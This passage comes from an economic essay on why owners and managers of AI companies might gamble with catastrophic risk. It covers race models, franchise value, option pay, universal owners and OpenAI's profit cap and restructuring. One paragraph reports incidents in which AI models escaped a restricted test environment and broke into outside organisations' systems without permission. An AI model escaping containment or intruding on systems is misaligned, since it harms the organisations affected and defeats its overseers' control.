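*V* > *I* / [(1 − 2*S*)π]

Suppose *V* is $300 billion, *I* is $100 billion, π is 80% and the runner-up gets nothing. The table shows the payoffs in billions of dollars.

| Cost of ruin to each player | Deploy first | Let the rival deploy | Gain from going first |
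|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | −260 | −400 | 140 |
| 10,000 | −1,860 | −2,000 | 140 |

Each player expects to lose money by deploying but does it anyway, because not deploying would be worse. With the lower cost of ruin, a player will deploy for any prize above $125 billion, but deployment is profitable on average only if the prize exceeds $625 billion, and the two players together gain only if it exceeds $1,125 billion. Tan calls the range from $125 billion to $625 billion the "suicide region". Raising the cost of ruin to $10,000 billion leaves the region's lower limit unchanged and moves its upper limit to $2,625 billion.

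The incentive to go first is stronger if each player thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. Suppose a player puts its own chance of success at 80% and its rival's at 70%. With the lower cost of ruin, the gain from going first rises from $140 billion to $340 billion. This player would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing, and a higher cost of ruin would make it more eager to do so. Tan calls the extra incentive created by this belief the saviour premium.

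The calculation assumes that if one player waits, the other deploys immediately. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that holds back keeps the peace, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent. But AI developers don't know for certain what their rivals will do. Let *r* be the probability that the rival deploys if the player waits, and suppose that if the rival doesn't, nobody deploys and nobody gains or loses. Deploying first is then better only if *r* is above 65% with the smaller loss from ruin, or above 93% with the larger one. So a larger catastrophe does deter a player with real doubts about whether its rival will deploy.

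Tan discusses a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) in which mutual restraint is stable if the danger outweighs the advantage of going first. He replies that their model covers the choice before a race begins, while his covers a race already under way. That seems to be how the models differ, but whether a rival has passed the point of holding back is a question of fact. Tan also predicts that a limited AI disaster would slow the race only if it led governments to change the payoffs. This prediction is likewise much stronger if *r* is close to 100%.

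### From states to companies

Tan is mainly thinking of the United States and China, and he sets *S* close to zero because he expects the loser to be dominated militarily, politically and economically. But a company that comes second still has customers, legal rights and usually a buyer. With the figures above, a runner-up's share of more than about 29% would remove the incentive to go first.

The assumption that an accident would ruin every company equally holds only for the most extreme accidents, such as human extinction, which would kill the owners of every developer. After a survivable accident, the company responsible would face lawsuits and might collapse, while its rivals could pick up its customers. Suppose an accident would cost the responsible company $1,000 billion, its whole value, and a rival only $100 billion, because of stricter regulation. Deploying first would then be worth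 −$60 billion and waiting −$20 billion, so the company would wait. The loss no longer cancels out of the comparison because it depends on which company causes the accident, although limited liability still keeps the company's owners from counting any harm beyond its value.

Governments can also order all the developers in their territory to wait, which would lower *r* for all of them at once, but no authority can do this to rival states. If a developer's main competitors are in another country, its own government's orders would not reassure it, and the race between companies would look more like Tan's.

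Trout describes a pressure on companies that does not depend on AGI. A start-up that stops growing can lose its investors and be closed or sold to owners who want to grow more aggressively. He argues that for many start-ups, falling behind is a more obvious threat to survival than a rare accident. Competition encourages them to fix common faults, such as false answers from chatbots, because unreliable products sell badly, but preventing a rare catastrophe wins few customers. As evidence, he cites reports that leading companies rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or completed them only after release. A race could explain the rushed tests, but managers who thought the danger was small might also rush them.

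### Is AI a winner-take-most market?

No developer had a commanding lead in late 2026, and commentators who saw a two-horse race at the frontier disagreed about which two companies were in it. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, named Anthropic and OpenAI. He gave their models the same score and estimated annualised revenue at $81 billion for Anthropic and about $70 billion for OpenAI. Eight days later, Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, named Anthropic and Google.

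Second place currently brings in a lot of revenue. Pejic put third-quarter revenue at $17 billion for Anthropic and $10 billion for OpenAI, which gives OpenAI 37% of their combined total, well above the 23% at which the laggard in the example stops gambling. But owners care about profit, and OpenAI's operating loss was 24 times Anthropic's. Parekh also put OpenAI's computing commitments at $750 billion, not far short of Anthropic's. A company with commitments this large may need a large share of the market to cover its costs, so second place could be worth little to its owners despite high revenue. OpenAI's commitments also make its financial cushion thinner than its valuation suggests.

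Cheaper competitors are close behind the leading AI companies. Many offer open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that in September the best of these was three points behind the leading closed model on a common index, at 60% of the price, and estimated the usual lag at about four months. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, 93 days behind the frontier in early December, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judged that open models could do many of the coding tasks that had taken Anthropic's annualised revenue past $65 billion.

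Fast followers make it harder for one developer to keep the whole prize, but they can also increase the pressure to hurry. If a rival will match a new model in 93 days regardless of when it is released, a month of extra safety testing uses up about a third of the developer's lead. The developer loses less of its lead if followers learn mainly by studying the released model, because a later release then delays them too.

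There is also evidence that the leaders can keep their lead. Pejic argues that money buys better models, so the need for capital keeps most competitors out. Axios recalled that in early 2025 a cheap model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had prompted a warning of an "extinction-level event" for venture firms that had bet everything on the leading laboratories. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have released much stronger models and greatly increased their revenue.

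Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, considers the market's structure unsettled and describes four possible futures, which differ in whether AI models become interchangeable and how much they cost to build. Only the future in which models stay distinct and very expensive to build justifies the leading laboratories' valuations, and even there he expects a few companies to share the profits. Suppliers of chips and computing do well in all four. This may help explain why Nvidia's chief executive, whose company sells chips to AI developers of every kind, told Axios that people should use excellent open models.

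Investors' valuations don't show whether one company will take the whole market. By Parekh's figures, Anthropic and OpenAI were each worth about $1.2 trillion in late November. Investors might pay that if they expected both companies to prosper, or if they expected one to be worth $2.4 trillion and the other nothing but couldn't tell which. In the second case, each company would have the laggard's reason to gamble despite being level with its rival.

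Some executives expect far more than a large market share. Trout cites Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who has predicted that AGI will bring change ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and Dario Amodei, who has compared it to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Such statements help companies raise money, so they may overstate what the speakers believe. Trout argues that these beliefs, if sincere, would influence behaviour whether or not they were accurate. An executive who thought the first company to build AGI would decide humanity's future might see second place as nearly worthless, even if it earned tens of billions of dollars a year.

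## What restrains owners from gambling

Limited liability, fund managers' pay and a close race between developers can all encourage gambling with an AI company, but the owners of a leading developer also have a lot to lose. An accident could destroy a company worth more than a trillion dollars. Most managers dislike risks to their jobs and fortunes, the largest investors also own many of the businesses that a catastrophe would damage, and human extinction would leave nobody to benefit from any profit. If these restraints are strong, limited liability may have little effect in practice.

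### The value of staying in business

Franchise value is the value of a company's expected future profits, which owners lose if an accident destroys the company. The prospect of losing those profits can make owners careful. If *W* is everything the owners would lose, a safeguard that cuts the yearly chance of ruin from *p*₁ to *p*₂ is worth this much to them each year:

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) × *W*

A safeguard that halves a 1% yearly chance of a $10 trillion accident is worth $50 billion a year to society. If the accident would also wipe out a company worth $1.75 trillion, about as much as SpaceX when it went public, the safeguard is worth $8.75 billion a year to the company's owners. They would buy it for $5 billion a year but not for $20 billion. Owners with only $100 billion at stake would not buy it even for $5 billion. If the larger company's owners could buy precautions gradually, with each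 $5 billion a year halving the remaining chance, they would spend $6.4 billion a year, about a third of what would be best for society.

Franchise value can also shrink. At Anthropic's offer price, the safeguard would be worth about $5.5 billion a year to its shareholders, so if the shares fell 10%, they would no longer gain from paying $5 billion for it. A large franchise also protects the public only from plans that are bad for the company. A one-percentage-point increase in the chance of ruin would cost the owners of the $1.75 trillion company $17.5 billion on average, so they would accept it for a plan that otherwise added $20 billion to the company's value, even if the plan did $100 billion of harm on average.

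The calculation assumes that the accident would destroy the company. Trout distinguishes accidents that hurt customers, who can take their business elsewhere, from accidents that hurt strangers. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to an opinion piece by Angelo Calvello in Institutional Investor. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered three organisations' systems without permission during tests. By November, investors valued both companies more highly than they had in the first half of the year. The harm was small and other news may have affected the valuations more, but the owners did not lose much of their franchise value to these incidents.

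Managers may also care less about a rare accident than long-term owners would. Trout cites research by John Downer, who points out that managers usually stay in their jobs for only a few years and must satisfy investors every quarter. A chief executive who skipped the $5 billion safeguard for five years would save $25 billion and have a 95% chance of leaving before any accident happened.

### Fear of lawsuits and fear of running out of money

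Evans and Gilpatric (2017), whose model Trout summarises, showed that franchise value can either raise or lower a company's level of care. In their model, a company can fail because it can't pay the damages from an accident, or because its profits are too low to cover its bills. The owners lose their future profits either way. Precautions reduce the risk of the first kind of failure, but they cost money and so increase the risk of the second.

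Fear of lawsuits can make owners take more care than is efficient. Suppose a company has $30 billion of assets and expects future profits worth $100 billion. A $1 billion precaution would cut the chance of a $40 billion accident by 2 percentage points. This would prevent $0.8 billion of harm on average, so the precaution is not worth its cost to society if new owners could keep the business running after a bankruptcy. Owners who considered only the company's current assets would value it at $0.6 billion and turn it down, but owners who would also lose the future profits would value it at $2.6 billion and buy it.

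Now suppose the company is so short of cash that spending the $1 billion would raise its chance of running out of money by 2 percentage points. The precaution would no longer reduce the owners' chance of losing the company, so they would refuse it even if the accident threatened $10 trillion of harm. Evans and Gilpatric found that when the fear of running out of money dominates, companies take even less care than the judgment-proof model predicts.

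The model assumes that a company's profits cluster around one most likely level. Evans and Gilpatric acknowledged that a company launching a major product might instead expect either a big success or a failure, which describes many AI start-ups well. In that case, care rises and falls less regularly as assets grow, though Trout thinks the main lesson still holds.

Evidence from polluters supports the model's account of running out of money. *Firm-Level Financial Resources and Environmental Spills* (Cohn and Deryugina, 2018) found that American companies had more spills when their cash flow was low that year or earlier. Spills were unrelated to later cash flow, so they probably did not cause the low cash flow. In two natural experiments, spills rose after companies unexpectedly lost money and fell after they unexpectedly gained it.

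In *Down the Tubes*, Ohlrogge (2023) followed about 350 companies that eventually declared bankruptcy. As bankruptcy approached, they exceeded the limits in their water pollution permits 50% more often. After they filed, the rate of violations returned to its earlier level. Limited liability alone does not easily explain this drop, since a bankrupt company's owners have little left to lose. Filing frees up cash by pausing payments on old debts, and it also brings court supervision. Either could have helped reduce violations.

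*Pollution-Shifting vs. Downscaling* (Bellon and Boualam, 2024) found that oil and gas companies polluted more intensively as their finances worsened. Gilje had found that companies in the same industry took fewer drilling risks when they were in distress. These results are compatible because lenders lose money on a dry well, while much of the harm from pollution falls on the public. A distressed company can therefore become more cautious in its business while taking less care to avoid harming others.

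Anthropic has enough cash that it could plausibly fear a disaster more than running out of money. That would change if its revenue stalled. Smaller laboratories that need a new funding round every year may already be more afraid of running out of money.

### Why options do not always make managers reckless

Managers, like founders, often have their careers and savings tied to one company. Boards use stock options to make managers more willing to take risks, but options can also make them less willing.

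Suppose a share is worth $100 and a gamble would make it worth either $50 or $150, with equal odds. The manager has no other wealth, and her satisfaction grows with the square root of her money. The last column shows the certain sum she would value as much as the gamble.

| What she holds | Value if she plays safe | Value if she gambles | Worth of the gamble to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| One share | $100 | $50 or $150 | $93.30 |
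| Option to buy at $20 | $80 | $30 or $130 | $71.20 |
| Option to buy at $100 | $0 | $0 or $50 | $12.50 |

The manager with the $100 option gambles because she has nothing to lose. The manager with the $20 option refuses. She dislikes the gamble more than the shareholder does because the same $50 price swing is a larger part of what she owns. Ross (2004) called this the magnification effect. He also noted that options make executives richer, which changes how much they mind a given risk.

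*Does Option Compensation Increase Managerial Risk Appetite?* (Carpenter, 2000) models a risk-averse manager who holds a call option on the assets he controls and can adjust their riskiness over time. The manager sometimes takes less risk than he would with his own money, and giving him more options reduces that risk further. But as the value of the assets approaches zero, the risk he chooses grows without limit.

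Option-like pay is most dangerous at a company that is already failing. Early employees of Anthropic or OpenAI whose options have an exercise price far below today's share price are like the manager with the $20 option. Someone hired near the peak, whose options would be worthless if the share price fell, is more like the manager with the $100 option.

### What companies did about a newly discovered danger

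*Growing Out of Trouble?* (Gormley and Matsa, 2011) studied 2,209 companies whose workers had been exposed to a chemical before scientists identified it as a carcinogen. The discovery made these companies more likely to have to pay large damages years later. The worst precedent was asbestos, which had bankrupted at least 85 companies. If shareholders' ability to walk away from a company's debts dominated decisions, one would expect the financially weak companies to have taken more risks or moved money out of victims' reach.

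Most of the weak companies instead tried to make themselves safer. Those at high risk of bankruptcy grew by 38% to 48% more than similar companies without the exposure, while those at low risk did not grow. Much of the growth came from buying large, unrelated businesses that generated plenty of cash. The companies financed this growth mainly with equity, which reduced their reliance on debt.

This growth seems to have served managers better than shareholders. Exposed companies paid takeover premiums 13.7 percentage points higher than other buyers, and their shares did worse when they announced the deals. Chief executives who expanded their companies substantially were less likely to lose their jobs later. Growth was largest where managers owned more of the shares and outsiders had little power over them.

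Companies with strong outside governance, low ownership by managers and many institutional shareholders did not grow. They paid more cash out to shareholders, which Gormley and Matsa interpreted as what shareholders wanted. That money is then unavailable to workers who fall ill. Companies controlled by shareholders thus behaved much as the theory of limited liability predicts, while restraint at other companies came mostly from managers protecting themselves.

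*CEO Compensation and Corporate Risk* (Gormley, Matsa and Milbourne, 2013) used the same kind of discovery to test the effect of convex pay. A typical liability came to about 5% of a company's assets, enough to raise the median chance of financial distress 30-fold. Nobody had expected the discovery, so boards could not have designed chief executives' existing pay with it in mind.

Chief executives with more convex pay did less to offset the new danger over the next three years. They built up less cash, reduced debt less, cut research spending less and made fewer diversifying acquisitions. The variance of share returns rose on average after the discovery, and it rose 50% more where pay was one standard deviation more convex. Boards had not assigned pay at random, but the results held when Gormley and colleagues controlled for fixed differences between managers. *CEO Compensation Incentives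 and Playing It Safe* describes the wider evidence on options and risk-taking as mixed, and much of it can't separate the effect of pay on risk from the effect of risk on pay.

Boards quickly made new awards less convex, but sitting chief executives' total incentives took three to five years to change significantly. An AI company that discovered a new danger might similarly have to operate for years under incentives it had designed for a safer business.

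*Playing it Safe?* (Gormley and Matsa, 2014) found that companies took less risk after state laws protected their managers from hostile takeovers. They held more cash and made over a quarter more diversifying acquisitions, even though the acquisitions lowered their share prices. The effect on acquisitions was stronger where managers owned more of the company. Anthropic's founders have a large stake and voting control, so this evidence suggests they would be reluctant to risk the company's survival.

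But both studies measured financial caution. Buying a cash-rich business makes a company less likely to go bankrupt but doesn't reduce its workers' risk of cancer. Likewise, an AI developer could respond to a dangerous model by raising more money while keeping the model in use. Founders also differ from ordinary executives. Trout cites research finding that technology founders are unusually optimistic and tolerant of risk, which is partly why they start companies.

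### Shareholders who own everything else

A universal owner is an investor, such as a large pension fund, that owns a small part of almost every listed company. If one of these companies harms the others, a universal owner bears part of the loss through its shares in them.

Suppose half of the harm from the $10 trillion accident would fall on other listed companies. The safeguard would then be worth $33.75 billion a year to the shareholders of the AI developer and those companies combined, compared with $8.75 billion to people who owned only the developer. Universal owners would therefore pay $20 billion for it, and would do so as long as at least $2.25 trillion of the harm fell on other companies they owned.

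Universal owners should also be less keen on a race between developers. An investor who owns shares in two listed developers gains nothing when one wins a market that the other would have won. In the earlier example, a developer skipped safety tests to improve its chance of winning a $100 billion market. If the extra sales came entirely from listed rivals, universal owners would oppose this, because they would bear the added risk of an accident without any gain.

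But universal owners would still ignore deaths, lost wages and other harms that don't reduce share prices. They also have little control over Anthropic or OpenAI, where founders, a trust and a foundation hold most of the formal power.

Investors may not know enough to use what influence they have. Calvello, a trustee of a police pension fund, argues that they have nothing like an audited financial statement for how a model behaves under stress. Shareholders in listed companies can vote and question the board, which he calls thin protection, but investors in private funds learn only what the fund managers choose to share. He adds that two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered did not know about it until Anthropic told them. An outside shareholder is unlikely to notice a breach that the victim itself missed.

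Even well-informed investors may leave campaigning for the safeguard to others. A pension fund that owns 1% of every company would get only 1% of the safeguard's benefit, or $337.5 million a year, and it would get this even if another fund did all the campaigning.

The carcinogen research also gives some reason to doubt the universal-owner argument, since companies with many institutional shareholders paid out cash when a danger emerged. It is not a direct test, because sick workers' losses did not spread to other companies in the institutions' portfolios. Institutions might behave differently if a disaster threatened everything they owned.

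### Owners would die too

Limited liability can't protect owners from human extinction. They would die along with everyone else, so their loss isn't capped in any ordinary sense, which seems to remove the incentive to gamble when the risk is extinction.

Self-preservation strongly deters owners from taking large risks, but only weakly from taking small ones. Suppose 1,000 owners and executives control a $1.75 trillion company, and each values their own life at $1 billion. A $1 billion precaution would reduce the chance of extinction by 1 in 10,000. They would turn it down, because it is worth only $275 million to them: $100 million for their lives and $175 million for the company. If the other 8 billion people valued their lives at only $1 million each, the same precaution would be worth $800 billion to them.

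Concern for other people could matter more. If the 1,000 decision-makers as a group valued each stranger's life at just $1,000, the precaution would be worth another $800 million to them, and they would buy it. The shared danger therefore restrains owners mainly if they care about more than themselves. Even then, someone certain that a rival would take the same risk might go ahead, as in Tan's model.

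Share prices add little to this restraint. The price of a share depends on what it might pay in each possible future, how likely that future is, and how much investors would value an extra dollar in it. After extinction, the share pays nothing and there are no investors. A one-off 1% chance of extinction would therefore lower the price of a $100 share by about $1, which is no more than it would fall if there were a 1% chance that the company alone would go bankrupt and leave its shareholders with nothing. Other shares and bonds would lose the same proportion of their value, so investors would have nowhere safer to put their money.

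*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models how AI could affect share prices when a sudden advance might either take income from ordinary households or cause extinction. AI agents wrote most of the paper from Chen's outline. In the case without extinction, the economy grows by 50% but households' consumption falls by a quarter. At the model's level of risk aversion, an extra dollar is then worth about 3.2 times as much to a household as before. AI companies' dividends more than triple, so their shares partly insure households against the loss.

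If the model is right, investors pay more for AI shares because the shares insure them against an AI advance that harms their livelihoods, and executives who hold shares gain from the higher price. With a 1% chance of such an advance each year, the price-dividend ratio of AI shares is roughly twice that of other shares. A higher chance of extinction reduces this premium, because the insurance pays nothing if nobody survives. Chen warns in the preface that another of the paper's propositions is wrong, but this result follows directly from the pricing formula.

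Executives' shares give them no more reason to prevent extinction than to prevent an equally likely bankruptcy, since the shares become worthless either way. Share prices are a poor guide to whether investors take the danger seriously. Anthropic sold shares after warning about existential risk, and buyers may have dismissed the warning, or believed it and seen no reason to pay much less.

### Whether competition and overconfidence matter more

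Trout expected limited liability to be the main problem, as he had argued in earlier work, but concluded that other distortions mattered more. He thought the judgment-proof model was too simple because it leaves out future profits and everything founders want besides money. He put more weight on the race for market share, safety research that rivals can copy, and overconfidence.

Overconfidence can cause an accident even if owners would have to pay for all the harm. Suppose five developers could each gain $40 billion by releasing a model that might do $10 trillion of damage, so releasing it makes sense only if the chance of an accident is below 0.4%. The true chance is 1%, and the developers estimate it at 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% and 1.8%. Their average estimate is right, but the developer who estimates 0.2% releases the model. Trout calls this a version of the winner's curse, the tendency of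 an auction's winner to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize. Companies can learn from frequent mistakes, but they get few chances to correct their estimates of a rare catastrophe.

An accident at one developer could also damage its rivals. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, the whole American nuclear industry faced a public and regulatory backlash. Plant owners realised that each company's future depended on the others' conduct, so they set up an institute to inspect one another. AI developers have a similar reason to police each other, but until they do, each can save money on safety while its rivals bear part of the risk.

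Trout's ranking is a judgement, and it depends on the size of the accident. He asked about a $20 billion liability, which the leading developers could now pay, so limited liability understandably seemed unimportant. In a $10 trillion accident, the owners of a $1.75 trillion company would lose less than a fifth of that amount. The losses they would not bear could distort their decisions even if they judged the odds perfectly and had no rivals.

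The explanations predict that different events would make a developer more careful.

| Explanation | Event that should increase care |
|---|---|
| Limited liability | Owners or lenders become responsible for more of the harm |
| Shortage of money | The company raises cash, with its liabilities unchanged |
| Competition | A close rival falls behind or agrees to slow down |
| Overconfidence | A near miss shows that the company had underestimated a danger |

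Researchers might isolate the first explanation by using *Apex Oil*, a 2008 American court ruling that made it harder for bankrupt companies to escape responsibility for certain pollutants, so more of the cost fell on their creditors. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) found that affected companies' bond prices fell and their loans became more expensive, so lenders evidently took the change seriously. Researchers could compare a company's releases of those pollutants with its releases of others, which would hold its finances, managers and competitors constant.

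Anthropic's listing is a less clean test because it gave the company more cash and its owners more to lose at the same time. The July break-ins are a more promising test because they revealed a danger without much change to either company's finances. If OpenAI and Anthropic spent longer on testing afterwards, even with rivals close behind, that would suggest they had underestimated the risk. If they lengthened their tests only when no rival was about to release a model, competition would better explain why they had tested for less time before.

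## Profit caps and nonprofit control at OpenAI

In 2019, OpenAI tried to weaken the incentive to pursue enormous profits by limiting how much any investor or employee could receive. It had been a nonprofit funded by donations since 2015, but expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff. OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" company that could sell stakes to investors and give stakes to employees. Each holder could receive no more than a fixed multiple of the original investment, and anything above that went to the nonprofit.

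The nonprofit's board controlled the new company. Investors and staff signed agreements that put OpenAI's charter ahead of their own returns. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and only directors without one could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI also said it was willing to merge with a developer that shared its values, even if its investors got nothing, to avoid a race that would make safety hard to prioritise.

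First-round investors could receive up to 100 times their money. TechCrunch pointed out that a $10 million investment would reach that limit only after returning $1 billion, and that some observers doubted OpenAI would behave differently from any other AI start-up. OpenAI negotiated later investors' limits individually and expected them to be lower. Microsoft was not part of the first round, according to Fortune (2019). By 2021 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was describing the cap as "single digits now", according to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, a forum post written to correct the belief that the 100-fold limit applied to all investors.

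### The cap as a pair of options

The cap's effect on incentives can be derived from its published terms, although OpenAI did not describe the cap in terms of options. The derivation below shows what someone who cared only about money would prefer, not how OpenAI's investors behaved.

Treat everyone with a capped stake as one group that receives all the company's value after debts until it reaches its limit. Let *V* be the value of the company, *D* its debts and *C* the most that the group can receive. Then:

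Capped investors: max(*V* − *D*, 0) − max(*V* − *D* − *C*, 0)

Nonprofit: max(*V* − *D* − *C*, 0)

The first term for the investors is the call option that shareholders in any indebted company hold. The second is a call option with a higher exercise price that the investors have in effect sold to the nonprofit. Traders call this combination a call spread. Its value rises with *V* between the two exercise prices and is flat on either side.

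In this example, the company has no debts and can choose between a safe plan that returns 20 times the money invested and a gamble with a 10% chance of returning 400 times that amount and a 90% chance of returning nothing. The table gives results as multiples of the investment.

| | Safe plan | Gamble succeeds | Gamble, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors without a cap | 20 | 400 | 40 |
| Investors capped at 100 times | 20 | 100 | 10 |
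| Nonprofit, above the cap | 0 | 300 | 30 |

Without a cap, investors prefer the gamble because it is worth 40 to them on average, compared with 20 for the safe plan. With the cap, the gamble is worth only 10 to them, so they prefer the safe plan. In this case the cap makes investors turn down a gamble that would have doubled the company's average value. That is good if the gamble also endangers the public, but bad if it is a long shot at a cure for cancer. The cap discourages both kinds of gamble because its effect depends on how much a success would pay, not on who would be hurt by a failure.

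The nonprofit gets nothing from the safe plan, so on financial grounds it should prefer any gamble with even a small chance of taking the company past the cap. The next table varies only the gamble's chance of success.

| Chance of success | Average return | Uncapped investors | Capped investors | Nonprofit, if it wanted only money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 16 | Safe plan | Safe plan | Gamble |
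| 10% | 40 | Gamble | Safe plan | Gamble |
| 25% | 100 | Gamble | Gamble | Gamble |

At 4%, the gamble destroys value and even uncapped investors would refuse it, but the nonprofit would expect to receive 12 times the investment instead of nothing. The nonprofit is like the shareholders of a heavily indebted company, and the capped investors are like its lenders. The 2019 design therefore gave control to the party with the most convex financial claim. Because the nonprofit's financial interest favored such gambles, any restraint had to come from its mission.

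There was some reason to rely on the mission, because the nonprofit's directors could not keep its money for themselves, and the voting rule barred directors with financial stakes from voting on the decisions where those stakes mattered most. But a director who thought OpenAI's charity could do immense good might count that money as part of the mission. The mission also included both building safe artificial general intelligence and sharing its benefits, so a sincere director could favour speed.

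The cap also has no effect on gambles that pay less than 100 times the investment. Investors would choose a 25% chance of 90 times their investment over the safe plan, because they would expect 22.5 times rather than 20. If the gamble also harmed strangers by an average of 10 times the investment, it would be worth only 12.5 times to everyone combined, but investors would still choose it.

A lower profit cap does more to discourage risk-taking. Investors capped at nine times their money would not want the company to take more risk once it could reliably pay them that amount, because they would share in any further loss but not in any further gain. Before that point they would still gamble, because a 40% chance of nine times their money has an expected value of 3.6 times, which beats a certain return of three times. Caps work best at a company that has already succeeded, whereas debt and preferred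 shares create the strongest temptation to take risks at one that is struggling.

### November 2023

On 17 November 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying it no longer had confidence in his ability to lead OpenAI. Senior staff, led by the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the chief technology officer Mira Murati, had raised concerns about his honesty and his handling of safety and commercialisation. No shareholder had the votes to stop the dismissal. Many employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had promised every employee a job. The board took Altman back five days after dismissing him, and most of the directors who had voted against him soon left.

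*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, attributes the reversal to who owned a share of OpenAI's future profits. It builds on work by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who call the tendency of listed companies to shed their social commitments "amoral drift". In their account, a shareholder cares about the harm a company does only as far as she feels responsible for it. Suppose a bidder offers to buy a clean company at a premium and run it in a dirtier way, and one shareholder would gain $1,000 by selling. If the decision were hers alone, she would give up $50,000 to prevent the damage. But if she has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding the outcome, the damage counts for only $5 in her decision, so she sells. Directors who foresee such bids adopt the dirtier policy first to keep their jobs. Many also believe, wrongly according to Hart and Zingales,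 that the law requires them to maximise the share price.

OpenAI was private, so it had no dispersed shareholders to tempt, and its board had no duty to make money for shareholders. The Harvard chapter argues that the pressure came instead from "superstakeholders", staff and suppliers who own equity. Like lenders, employees on a plain salary and suppliers waiting for payment usually want a stable company, but equity gives them a shareholder's interest in profit. They can also cripple the company by withdrawing their work or their servers, which most shareholders cannot do. Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off.

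Staff had a lot of money at stake that week because they were waiting to sell shares to outside investors, some of whom began pulling out and considered valuing the equity at zero. The sale closed in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Ignoring dilution, an employee whose shares were worth $1 million at the earlier price could now sell them for almost $2.8 million. A profit cap would not have changed that employee's incentives unless it was set below about three times the shares' earlier value.

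Microsoft's offer also weakened the board's position, regardless of the directors' courage. A board that thinks a company has become dangerous might accept the company's collapse for the sake of the board's mission. But if the same people were going to do the same work at Microsoft, OpenAI's collapse would only have removed the nonprofit's say over the work, without stopping it.

The chapter's account of motives is, by its own admission, speculative, and other explanations also fit the events. The dismissal surprised employees, many of whom may have trusted Altman more than directors they rarely saw. The chapter also suggests that directors so far from daily operations might not have sensed how employees and Microsoft would react. One former director defended the decision as an attempt to strengthen OpenAI and insisted that the nonprofit mission "comes first". On that view, the board used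 the power the structure was meant to give it, and lost because it had not prepared for the response.

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen was harsher, calling the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The dismissal looks like an attempt to do so, but its failure is stronger evidence for his view than if the nonprofit had never tried.

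Staff had money at stake and many of them liked their leader, so their revolt cannot show which mattered more. The Harvard chapter's account would be much stronger if employees with more unsold shares had been more willing to threaten to leave than colleagues with similar jobs and fewer shares. Even then, the episode would be poor evidence that equity makes staff want to take risks, because they were trying to prevent a sudden loss on shares that had nearly tripled in value, as a cautious owner would. The episode does show that formal power to dismiss a chief executive is of little use if the people needed to run the company can leave together and have somewhere to go.

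### From a planned split to the 2025 recapitalisation

In December 2024, OpenAI published a plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the change, said the plan would have made the nonprofit a separate philanthropy with no explicit role in AI safety. OpenAI argued that donations and capped profits could not cover the enormous cost of its research.

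That argument is stronger for some caps than for others. At the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI sought in late 2026, a new investor with a 100-fold cap would reach it only if the company became worth $125 trillion, roughly the world's yearly economic output. Even a tenfold cap would take effect only above $12.5 trillion. Accepting either cap would mean giving up nothing for an investor who thought such values impossible, but a lot for one who saw a small chance of far larger values. A cap is supposed to make the latter investor less eager for long shots.

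OpenAI's financiers influenced the outcome. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, made $22.5 billion of funding conditional on the restructuring, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025). This counts against the Harvard chapter's description of the threat from traditional shareholders as "virtually nonexistent". OpenAI's need for cash gave SoftBank leverage, even though SoftBank supplied no researchers and, in this deal, no servers.

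A nonprofit has no shareholders, so usually only its directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce the directors' duties. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI first proposed to remove the nonprofit from oversight of the business, but agreed to keep it in charge after pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based. OpenAI announced the revised plan in May 2025, reached a provisional agreement with Microsoft in September and completed the restructuring on 28 October.

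The recapitalisation abolished the caps. All shareholders now own ordinary stock that rises and falls in proportion to the company's value, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft received 27%. Current and former employees and other investors held the rest. Taylor (2025), who chairs the board, promised in *Built to benefit everyone* that the Foundation would initially spend $25 billion on health research and on technical work to make society more resilient to AI.

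Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion and reportedly had a claim to about 49% of OpenAI's profits, according to The Decoder. It exchanged this larger, capped share for a smaller share without a cap. If the cap had been nine times its investment, or $117 billion, Microsoft would gain from the exchange only if the total paid out exceeded about $433 billion. The change therefore gave it more reason to favour very large outcomes.

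Under the old structure, OpenAI had also promised not to give investors commercial licences to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Under the 2025 deal, Microsoft retained access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, including any AGI that an independent panel verifies, according to Fortune (2025). The old exclusion had limited what Microsoft could gain if OpenAI built AGI, the outcome that makes racing most tempting.

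The change had the opposite effect on the nonprofit. The table compares its old and new claims in billions of dollars, assuming the caps totaled $1 trillion. It leaves out debts, later share sales and a warrant the Foundation also received.

| Value of OpenAI | Old claim: everything above the caps | New claim: 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 130 |
| 1,250 | 250 | 325 |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 2,600 |

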